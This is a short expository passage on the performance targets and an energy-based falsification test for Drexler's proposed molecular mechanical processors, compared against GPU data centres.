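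The mechanical targets show how far molecular logic has to go. A gate running at a gigahertz would complete a million cycles in a millisecond, so the 2028 test is very lenient. Matching the arithmetic of the 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt site would take about 700 billion of Drexler's processors, which would mean making about 20,000 a second for a year. An energy measurement could count against the idea before anyone builds a processor. The Landauer limit is over 200 times the energy loss calculated for Drexler's gate, so if a real reversible gate running at a gigahertz lost more than that limit, the calculations behind the technology's main advantage would be wrong.
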